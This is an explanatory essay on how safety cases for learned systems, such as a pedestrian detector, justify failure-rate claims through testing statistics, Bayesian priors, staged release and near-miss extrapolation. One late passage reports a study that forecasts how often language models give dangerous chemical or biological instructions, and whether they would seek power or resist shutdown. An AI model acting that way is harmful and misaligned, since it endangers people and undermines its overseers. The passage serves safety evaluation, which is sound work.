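# How safety cases justify predictions of a learned system's behaviour when no person can check the derivation

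## What a safety case must predict about a learned system

A safety case is an organised argument in which a developer or operator uses evidence to justify the claim that its system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and developers of self-driving cars all write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly showed that their products were safe by following fixed design rules. Critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine their own systems as a whole. With a safety case, everyone starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer must argue that it is safe. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument before anyone decides whether to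 license or deploy the system.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that bears on a claim. The argument arranges these in a hierarchy with one significant claim at the top, where each claim is supported by smaller claims or directly by evidence. The top claim has to be about outcomes. A claim about process, such as "Our engineers tested it with the best available methods", is not enough because it could be true of a dangerous system.

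Safety cases have spread, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence of their effect. Most practitioners think well of them, although some critics say they create false confidence because a good case is so hard to write and review.

Every safety case predicts how a system will behave in a given use. Engineers have traditionally based this prediction on their understanding of the design. Most of that basis is missing for a learned system, because its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that people wrote. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand machine learning as well as this approach requires.

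### The pedestrian detector

Suppose a car maker wants to sell a car with a learned pedestrian detector. The detector receives camera images and reports the location of anyone in or near the car's path. The maker intends it for city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour, by day and at dusk, in dry weather or light rain. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

A demand is an occasion on which the detector has to act correctly. One occurs each time a person comes close enough to the car's path that the car may have to brake. The detector fails if it does not report the person in time for the car to stop. The illustrative requirement is fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands, or a probability of failure on demand below 0.0001.

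That probability is meaningful only for a specified operational profile, which is how often each kind of encounter occurs in real use. A taxi that works outside bars at closing time and a family car on the school run have different profiles, so a detector with the same weights can fail at different rates in the two cars.

1 in 10,000 is a lenient safety target. Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance "weak" at about 1 failure in 1,000, "modest" at 1 in a million and "strong" at 1 in a billion, the level they think aircraft and cars need to guard against fatal accidents. A miss may not cause a collision, because the pedestrian may step back or another sensor may trigger the brakes. But safety still depends heavily on the detector, because it is hard to give a self-driving car a backup that can find other road users without learned perception.

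### How a network computes its output

A neural network consists of units called neurons, which multiply their inputs by weights, add the results and pass on a number. Training sets the weights and a constant for each neuron. For example, a toy detector with two neurons receives two numbers between 0 and 1 about an image patch that contains a pedestrian: the strength of the upright outline, *x*, and the amount of glare, *g*.

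The first neuron computes 2*x* − *g* + 0.1. It passes on the result if positive and zero otherwise. The second neuron multiplies what it receives by 1.5 and subtracts 0.9, and the detector reports a pedestrian if the result is above zero. With an outline of *x* = 0.6 and glare of *g* = 0.5, the first neuron gives 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8. The second gives 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the detector reports the pedestrian. If the glare rises to 0.9, the first neuron gives 0.4 and the second gives −0.3, so the detector misses the same pedestrian.

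This computation from input to output is called the forward pass. Large networks have more elaborate parts, but they also consist of long chains of such arithmetic. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so the toy network, with three weights, needs six operations. The same count gives the usual estimate for large models. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) puts it at two operations per weight for every token. A token is a small piece of text or image that the model processes as a unit.

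The Alpamayo models from the chip maker NVIDIA are an example from driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a network that turns camera images and the car's recent motion into a short written rationale and a path for about the next six seconds. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, traced one run through the published code. Sixteen images, four from each of four cameras, pass through an image encoder of 27 transformer blocks (the standard layers of a language model) and a language component of 36 more. A final component, also of 36 blocks, starts from a random path and refines it ten times.

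*OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Roh, Kim and Kim, 2026) puts the total at about 11 billion weights, with 7.58 billion in the main language component. By the rule of two, that component performs about 15 trillion operations for every thousand tokens it processes. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of similar size, takes in thousands of tokens per run, so one run requires tens of trillions of operations. Li and colleagues cut the time per run from 717 to 151 milliseconds on a single graphics processor.

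*Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) estimates that NaVILA, a smaller model, used for navigation, with 8 billion weights, performs about 28 trillion operations to make one decision. The estimate uses the same rule, which leaves out part of the arithmetic. A person who did one operation a second, without sleep, would need almost 900,000 years to check the decision.

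Newer models are larger. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA (2026) launched in June, has 32 billion weights. The language model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It performs roughly 100 billion operations per token, or 100 trillion for a thousand-token answer.

### One exact input, and a situation

Running a learned system on one exact input derives the output step by step from the weights, the input and the rules of arithmetic. The derivation is finite, and a schoolchild could check any single step, but it has far too many steps for a person to check them all.

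"Exact" has to cover more than the camera images. Alpamayo draws the words of its rationale at random and starts its path from random numbers, so those draws belong to the input too. Computers also round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Two runs on the same input may therefore not be the same derivation unless the software prevents such differences. DeepSeek-AI wrote low-level routines so that its model would produce bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use.

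The car maker, however, needs to predict what happens in situations, meaning circumstances described in words, such as a pedestrian crossing at dusk. Each situation corresponds to an enormous set of exact inputs. Even for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, which are far cruder than anything a car would use, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. If only one in every 10^1,000 of them showed a pedestrian at dusk, the number that did would still have more than 23,000 digits.

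Running the network on one of these images shows how it behaves on that image only. The set of images is finite, so running the network on all of them would in principle count as a derivation, but no computer could ever finish. A single run, by contrast, is too long for a person to work through but takes a graphics processor less than a second. Nobody has even written down which arrays of pixels belong in the set because they show a pedestrian at dusk.

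The toy detector does not have these problems. Its second neuron gives a positive answer only when the first gives more than 0.6, which happens exactly when 2*x* − *g* is greater than 0.5. So the toy reports every pedestrian whose outline is stronger than 0.75, whatever the glare. This covers infinitely many inputs, and nobody had to run the network on any of them. Nobody has equally short algebra that covers a situation for a network with billions of weights.

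### What a reviewer can trace in conventional software

When programmers write control software by hand, a reviewer can predict what it will do by reading the code. Suppose a car is required to brake whenever an obstacle is closer than its stopping distance. A line in the program compares the distance to the obstacle with the stopping distance and calls the braking routine if the obstacle is closer. A reviewer who reads that line knows what it does for every distance and speed, including combinations that no one has tried.

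In the full procedure Bloomfield and Rushby set out, engineers first identify hazards and derive from them requirements for what the system should bring about in the world. A specification then defines how the system will behave to meet those requirements, and programmers implement it. Reviewers verify that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any code not derived from a requirement does no harm. The last check is needed because programs can contain code that serves no requirement. For example, a team that needs two trigonometric functions may install a library of two hundred.

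The procedure is a search for faults. Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the system, from a failure, which is an occasion when the system behaves wrongly. A reviewer who has good reason to think that few or no faults remain can predict that failures will be rare. This reasoning justifies trust in aircraft software at failure rates too low for any test programme to demonstrate.

A reviewer has very little to work on in a learned system. Jeon and colleagues count 3,462 lines of Python in the published code that runs Alpamayo, on top of standard libraries. A competent engineer could read it in a few days, but the code mostly prepares images, moves numbers about and calls for multiplications. Whatever distinguishes a pedestrian from a lamp post is in the 11 billion weights. No weight derives from a written requirement, so the check for stray code, a side task in ordinary software,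 would have to cover practically the whole network. Even defining a fault in a network is hard. When the toy missed a pedestrian in strong glare, no single number was clearly the wrong one, because changing the 2, the 1.5 or the 0.9 would have made it detect that pedestrian and altered its answer for others.

Conventional and learned software differ here in degree. Durán and Formanek point out in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that large conventional programs also have more possible paths than anyone can test. They are responding to the philosopher Julian Newman, who holds that well-designed software is not opaque, since its modules let people find and correct errors part by part. They reply that good design hides detail on purpose, so it brings some opacity with it. Both views seem partly right. A module hides its contents but has a stated task that a reviewer can check them against, whereas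 training produces no statement of what any part of the network is for.

### Opacity, and the four-colour theorem

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, but the definition applies unchanged to a learned system's forward pass.

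Durán and Formanek distinguish two forms of the idea. A person may lack access to the steps, perhaps because the machine discards them as fast as it makes them. Or the person may have every step but be unable to survey them, which means checking them all in the time available. Access is the smaller difficulty with a network, since an engineer can store every intermediate number, but no person could survey them all. Durán and Formanek argue that a reliable process can still justify belief in its results, though other philosophers dispute this.

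Even a readable kind of model can become opaque if it is large enough. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) takes models that everyone considers transparent, adds one suspect property at a time, and finds that size alone is enough to make them opaque. A small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, is easy to follow, but no reader can follow one with millions of questions. Predicting what such a tree does with an exact input can also be much easier than predicting what it does in a situation. A balanced tree with a million endpoints settles any one input in about twenty questions, which a person can easily check, but no person can work out what the tree does in general.

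People sometimes accept a derivation that none of them can check in full. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing all possible maps to a finite list of cases, which a computer checked in more than 1,000 hours, as Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* recounts. Appel and Haken wrote that nobody can check the proof without a computer. According to Appel, when Haken's son presented it at Berkeley, listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, and those under forty could not believe one that contained 700 pages of hand calculation.

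Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, review the philosophical debate over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. Thomas Tymoczko claimed in 1979 that a proof must be convincing, surveyable and open to formal statement, and that this one was not surveyable. He concluded that it had brought experiment into mathematics, because trusting the proof meant trusting a machine. Paul Teller answered that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof, and that an argument nobody can follow may still be valid. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly by experience, but added that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a human's.

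The mathematician Georges Gonthier had the more practical worry that rerunning the program was weak evidence, since every rerun repeats the programmer's mistakes. *Formal Proof* (Gonthier, 2008) describes the remedy, a version in which a small, separate program checks the logic of the entire proof, including the correctness of the code. This version was completed in 2005, and one line of it handles 20 million cases.

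If mathematicians may rely on a long computation that a sound machine has carried out, an engineer may rely in the same way on a forward pass for a single exact input. The comparison fails for a situation, which covers many possible inputs. A distinction that Secco and Pereira borrow from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler helps explain why. Local surveyability is the ability to check each step, and global surveyability is the ability to grasp that the steps, once done, are enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's readers lacked local surveyability but had global surveyability, because a human argument explained why the finite list of cases covers every map. No such argument shows that the images in a million successful runs of a pedestrian detector represent the images outside the test.

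### Three claims that a case may make

A safety case can make three claims about what a network will do, and each needs its own support. A version of each claim is true of the toy detector.

| Claim | Toy detector | Pedestrian detector | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does on this input | Reports the pedestrian at outline 0.6 and glare 0.5 | Reports the person in this recorded frame | A run of the network |
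| What it does on every input in a set | Reports every outline above 0.75, whatever the glare | Reports this person however the brightness varies, within a stated limit | Formal verification, a machine-checked proof for every input in a defined set |
| How often it fails over an operational profile | Misses half of all pedestrians if every mix of outline and glare is equally likely | Misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters | Failure-free tests on demands drawn from the profile; mechanistic estimates, which calculate a failure rate from the weights |

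The same network has a different miss rate under a different profile. If glare in the toy example never exceeds 0.5, and every mix within that limit is equally likely, the miss rate falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

A claim about every input in a set applies to each one, and it would also determine the miss rate if the set contained everything the car could meet, but no one can define such a set for city streets. A low miss rate doesn't guarantee the result on any particular input, and the misses could be scattered or all fall in one situation. Evidence about coverage, meaning which situations the tests included and how often, helps distinguish these two cases.

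The requirement for the pedestrian detector is a rate, so a proof about brightness can support it only together with an argument about how much of the operational profile the proof covers.

Interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs, supports none of the three claims directly. If engineers could show that the detector responds to the shape of a body and not to the zebra crossing that usually lies beneath it, they would have a reason to expect similar results on tested and untested images, which successful runs alone don't provide. They would still need to put a number on the detector's performance. A run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the detector in use and can slow or stop the car, reduces the harm from a wrong prediction, so the safety case can rely on a weaker one.

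## How many failure-free tests support a claimed failure rate

A car maker can gather evidence about its pedestrian detector's miss rate without understanding the network. It draws encounters at random from the operational profile, runs the detector on each one and counts the misses. If there are none, how low a miss rate the maker may claim depends mostly on how many encounters it tested.

### Three divided by the failure rate

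Suppose the detector misses each pedestrian with probability *p*, whatever happened in the other encounters. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high miss rate makes a long clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject a value of *p* at 95% confidence if it would give the observed run a chance of 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

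Taking logarithms turns this into *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. For a required rate of 1 miss in 10,000, the exact minimum is 29,956 encounters without a miss, and the approximation gives 30,000.

If the detector misses one pedestrian during testing, the maker would need about 47,000 encounters in total to support the same claim, and about 63,000 if it misses two. Even a detector that misses only 1 pedestrian in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 30,000 encounters.

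The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass the test only one time in twenty, and a worse detector would pass less often. It is not the probability that this particular detector's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. Calculating that probability also requires stating how probable it was before the tests.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same kind of statistics to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a self-driving fleet would have to cover without a death to show at 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. To show that its rate is a hundred times lower, it would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded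 that the fleets of the time would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the required miles, so test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft have to meet a much harder target. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the combined operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that this life is 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the critical failure rate can be no higher than about one per billion hours.

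In 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined what testing can contribute to a claimed failure rate. Their best-known result is that after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is about even. A simple way to derive this is to treat every hourly failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing. After *n* failure-free hours, the chance of *m* more is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is just over one half when *m* equals *n*.

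So 30,000 clean encounters give about even odds of another 30,000. If a thousand cars each meet ten pedestrians a day, they get through that number in three days. (The requirement itself would allow this fleet about one miss a day.)

For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires about a billion hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion in a 1993 paper on "the infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software". Yet aircraft software is certified, and its record is good. The even odds hold only "in the absence of other information", and aircraft engineers get a lot of other information from searching for faults.

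### Adding what the assessor already believes

Bayesian inference can combine such information with test results. Before testing, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities form the prior, which the assessor then updates on the results. But nobody can justify a complete prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that choosing a mathematically convenient curve for the prior adds assumptions the assessor has no grounds for. These assumptions can determine the conclusion when the tests produce few failures or none.

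In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only as much of the prior as the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the system has no relevant fault. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the system has no relevant fault, meaning that it will never fail on the demands in question. If it does have a fault, it fails with some unknown probability *p*. A fault-free system passes any number of tests, and a faulty one passes *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* successes, the chance of *m* more is therefore at least the minimum, over all values of *p*, of

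[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The worst *p* is an intermediate value, low enough for the fault to have escaped the tests but high enough for it to cause a failure in the next *m* demands. Tests would probably have exposed a fault that causes frequent failures, and a fault that almost never causes a failure will probably not cause one in those *m* demands either.

If θ = 0.9 and *m* = 10*n*, the expression becomes (0.9 + 0.1*x*^11)/(0.9 + 0.1*x*), where *x* = (1 − *p*)^*n*. Its minimum is 0.93, when *x* is about 0.78. For a detector that has passed 30,000 encounters, the worst case is a possible fault that would cause a miss about once in 120,000 encounters. Even then, the detector has a 93% chance of handling the next 300,000 encounters without a miss. The calculation that treated all failure probabilities as equally likely gives only 9%.

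Almost all of that difference comes from θ, as other starting values show.

| Prior confidence that there is no relevant fault | Least chance of ten times as many successes as in the tests |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 |

An assessor with θ = 0.9 could have claimed a probability of at least 90% before running any tests, because a fault-free system never fails. The 30,000 encounters raise this to 93%.

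In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case formulas for a wide family of partial priors, including the one above. They point out that a single failure in testing reduces the method's result to zero. The failure rules out a fault-free system, and the assessor has not stated how unreliable a faulty one might be, so the worst case is a system that fails almost every time. To get a useful result after a failure, the assessor needs grounds, before testing, for believing that the system is very reliable even if it is imperfect.

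Salako and Muhammad also calculated how many more tests a cautious assessor needs. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to claim a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. If the assessor keeps only a few facts about that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to 46,861 in one of their examples. If one failure occurs during testing, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320.

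### What could justify the prior for a network

For conventional software, θ is based on the search for faults. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest a way to estimate it. The assessor looks at similar systems that passed similar checks, finds the fraction that proved free of safety faults over long service, and lowers that fraction somewhat because the records are imperfect. Failure-free simulation can then raise the estimate.

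This seems hard to apply to a pedestrian detector, because nobody has a population of similar networks that turned out never to miss anyone. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which every detector made errors, and later work in which strong detectors still missed people. They use these results to argue that an assessor can reasonably set a lower bound above zero on the error rate. Those detectors are old, but θ for the claim "this network never misses a pedestrian" still looks close to zero.

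An assessor can make a weaker claim, such as 90% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in a million. The same 30,000 clean encounters then guarantee a much lower chance, only 69%, of another 300,000 clean ones, because the assessor must allow for rare misses even in a good detector.

The weaker statement is more useful for the requirement itself, which allows some misses. Zhao and colleagues give the formula in a 2019 paper and apply it to road deaths. They suppose that the developers aimed for a car a hundred times safer than a human driver. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the car meets that goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million.

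The formula gives the same pattern for the pedestrian detector with a design goal of 1 miss in a million. With 90% prior confidence that the detector meets that goal, about 7,500 encounters without a miss are enough to support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. With 50% confidence it takes about 30,000, and with 10% about 52,000. Raising prior confidence from 50% to 90% therefore cuts the testing to a quarter, while a sceptic with 10% confidence has to test more than the simple rule suggests.

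*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes that such confidence could come from generalisation bounds. These are theorems that limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data, given how engineers built, trained and verified it. Such evidence is appropriate because it concerns the network itself. But the theorems hold only if the new data come from the same source as the training data, which the safety case also has to show.

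In their two papers, Zhao and colleagues put more hope in the parts around the network. A subsystem that only brings the car to a safe stop can be simple enough for conventional verification, and confidence in it can support confidence in the whole car. This seems the most defensible source of a high θ at present. It works less well when the network misses a pedestrian, because the subsystem first has to detect the pedestrian.

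### Releasing the system in stages

No aircraft or fleet runs for a billion hours in its first year, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose gathering the evidence in stages over the system's life, a procedure they call bootstrapping. Suppose the first few copies will run for 100,000 hours in total in the first year. Given strong prior confidence and the tenfold rule, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to expect a year without failure. If the year passes without failure, its 100,000 hours support the same prediction for the next million, and three more tenfold steps reach a billion.

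Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, objects to staged release when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence, but points out that early users run a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but reply that this is ethically sound as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage, and that successful operation then reduces the estimated risk further.

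Whether the early risk is tolerable depends on θ. The worst-case chance of a failure in a tenfold stage is 7% when θ is 0.9 but 84% when θ is 0.1, and in the latter case the first stage amounts to an experiment on the public. Many of the people exposed to a self-driving car are pedestrians, who never agreed to be early users. Koopman's objection still largely holds for a learned detector, because the reply relies on the confidence that is hardest to justify.

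A failure during a stage also breaks the chain. Aviation deals with failures by reporting them, investigating them and repairing their causes. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and fixing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating while this happens and some repairs are imperfect. A network is harder to repair because retraining can change its answer on any input, including ones it used to get right.

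### Tests that share the same fate

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the real operational profile. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test rig must reproduce the actual environment and that whoever judges each result must judge correctly. They call statistical testing "a very demanding process" even for a target of 1 in 1,000.

Independence fails easily in driving. Thirty camera frames of the same person crossing the same road amount to roughly one test. If encounters came in groups of ten that always passed or failed together, 30,000 of them would count as only 3,000 independent tests, and the lowest miss rate the maker could claim would be 1 in 1,000.

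*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the assessor doubts that tests are independent. The model has two unknowns: the overall chance of a failure, and the chance of a failure immediately after another. The assessor states some confidence that tests are independent and some that they are linked, and the method again takes the worst case. The paper's examples are a nuclear plant's safety system and a self-driving car.

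One strange result is that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, a long run without failures eventually lowers confidence in the system. In some cases an assessor who sees no failures ends up less confident than one who sees a few. This happens because when failures cluster, a long clean run can be a lucky stretch of easy conditions, such as a month of dry, quiet streets. A few scattered failures are some evidence that failures don't cluster.

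Salako and Muhammad plot a similar effect in their 2026 study. In their example, an assessor wants to show that a classifier errs less than once in 100 decisions and has prior confidence that it errs less than once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the decisions are independent, confidence grows with each error-free decision. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises and then falls towards zero. When the doubt is small and the prior confidence is high, the curves stay close together over many decisions, so a maker could use such a plot to see how many tests are worth counting.

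### Changes to the software

The 3/*p* rule applies to one fixed detector in one fixed environment, but developers of self-driving cars keep updating their software while they test. Under a strict reading of the rule, each retraining resets the count of failure-free encounters to zero. A developer that releases a new detector every month would need 30,000 new encounters a month.

In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues consider two ways to count old tests towards a car's updated network. If a simple, unchanging safety subsystem accounts for most of the car's safety, its failure rate may stay roughly constant while the network changes. They call this only a first approximation, since a new network also changes which errors reach the subsystem. The second way is to treat the failure rates before and after the update as two unknowns and state what is known about how they are related, such as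 a degree of confidence that the new version is no worse. That confidence limits how much the old tests count towards the new version. The same method covers a move to a new city.

Another approach is to extrapolate the trend in test results. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models, which predict how fast software improves, to 51 months of records of human drivers taking over from a robotaxi company's test cars. They found the forecasts useful for planning tests but advise against basing safety decisions on them. Drivers who come to trust a car may take over less often, so takeovers can become rarer even if the car has not improved.

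When a team finds a miss and retrains the network, it must decide whether to start a new count of failure-free tests. Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes on record and assume that the repair changed nothing.

### Records that leave things out

A maker can count only the failures that somebody notices. If reviewers catch half of a detector's misses, 30,000 encounters with no recorded misses support a claim of at most 2 misses per 10,000 encounters, twice the rate the maker intended to claim.

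Even a correct count can mislead if it lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that allows or overrides each manoeuvre a car plans. It errs if it overrides a safe manoeuvre or allows a dangerous one. Before testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the total error rate is below about 1 in 9 billion, and wants to be 95% confident in a looser bound.

It makes no difference whether the records distinguish the two types of error until the monitor makes its first error, after about 900 billion clean decisions. If the record doesn't give that error's type, the assessor needs roughly another 10 billion clean decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the record gives the type and the assessor can defend a minimum rate for each type, the assessor needs about another 10 trillion. If the record gives the type but the assessor can defend a minimum only for the two types combined,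 no number of further clean decisions is enough.

A record that omits the type of error therefore gives more confidence than one that includes it. When the type is known, a worst-case assessor must consider that a good monitor might almost never make this kind of error, in which case seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor who doesn't know the type misses this possibility. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every combination of types that fits the count and using the lowest. The error rates here are far below anything a pedestrian detector could reach, so the lesson is the size of the gap rather than the particular numbers.

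It is hard to tell whether a decision was an error. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in simulation, and the study leaves out the uncertainty this adds.

### What Waymo's mileage supports

The largest published record for driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

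| Type of crash | Waymo's difference from the human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer |

Waymo's cars have had 7 pedestrian injury crashes, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, since the 95% interval for a count of 7 is roughly 3 to 14. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also corrects the human figures for unreported injury crashes, but not for serious-injury or airbag crashes. The record is strong evidence that the service as a whole has injured fewer people than human drivers would have on those streets.

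Waymo's record provides much less evidence about deaths. Its 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have about three fatalities over that distance, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it counts fatal crashes in its "serious injury or worse" category instead of reporting them separately.

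The miles also come from many software versions. Waymo pools them because smaller groups would give weaker statistics, and notes that recent versions account for most of the distance. A pooled average can't show that the latest release is as good as the one before. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. An overall rate can also hide worse results in particular situations. Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 95%, but front-to-rear ones fell by only 41%.

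These figures do not give a miss rate for a pedestrian detector, because Waymo publishes miles and crashes, while the requirement concerns encounters and misses, and many misses may cause no injury. Waymo judges whether each release is safe enough in a separate safety case. It treats the mileage as a later check on those judgements, not as proof that its cars are safe enough.

Kalra and Paddock's conclusion therefore still holds for a new system. Waymo reached 271 million miles by putting its cars into service, so the decision to put them into service had to rest on something other than those miles.

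### Extrapolating from near-failures

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close the system came to failing. A detector that barely detects a pedestrian gets the same mark as one that does so immediately. If each test also measured this margin, a maker might be able to predict failures too rare to see in testing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if asked again, because it chooses its words partly at random. Each request therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most requests in an evaluation may have tiny elicitation probabilities, but a few have larger ones, which give some evidence about the still riskier requests that millions of users will send.

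The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability *P* into a score, −ln(−ln *P*). For many distributions, the top scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. In an evaluation of 1,000 requests with one answer each, the behaviour would almost certainly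 not have appeared.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For several of Anthropic's Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores.

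The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Occasional very large errors matter more to a safety case than typical small ones. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, where its forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average.

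Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and "deployment" requests from the same source, and the "deployment" set was at most a thousand times larger. Schwarzer (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, shows that the forecast can be far too low when real use contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation lacked. For all eleven language models tested, it underestimated the chance that a response to a real user prompt labelled "toxic" would begin with an offensive word. Schwarzer proposes training models so that their failures are easier to forecast, and reports that this improved the forecasts, including on the toxic prompts.

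Road-safety researchers have long done something similar with near misses, which are useful because they are far more common than crashes. The researchers measure, for example, how many seconds remained before two road users would have collided, fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to zero, where a crash occurs. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study that applied this method to recordings from self-driving cars on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

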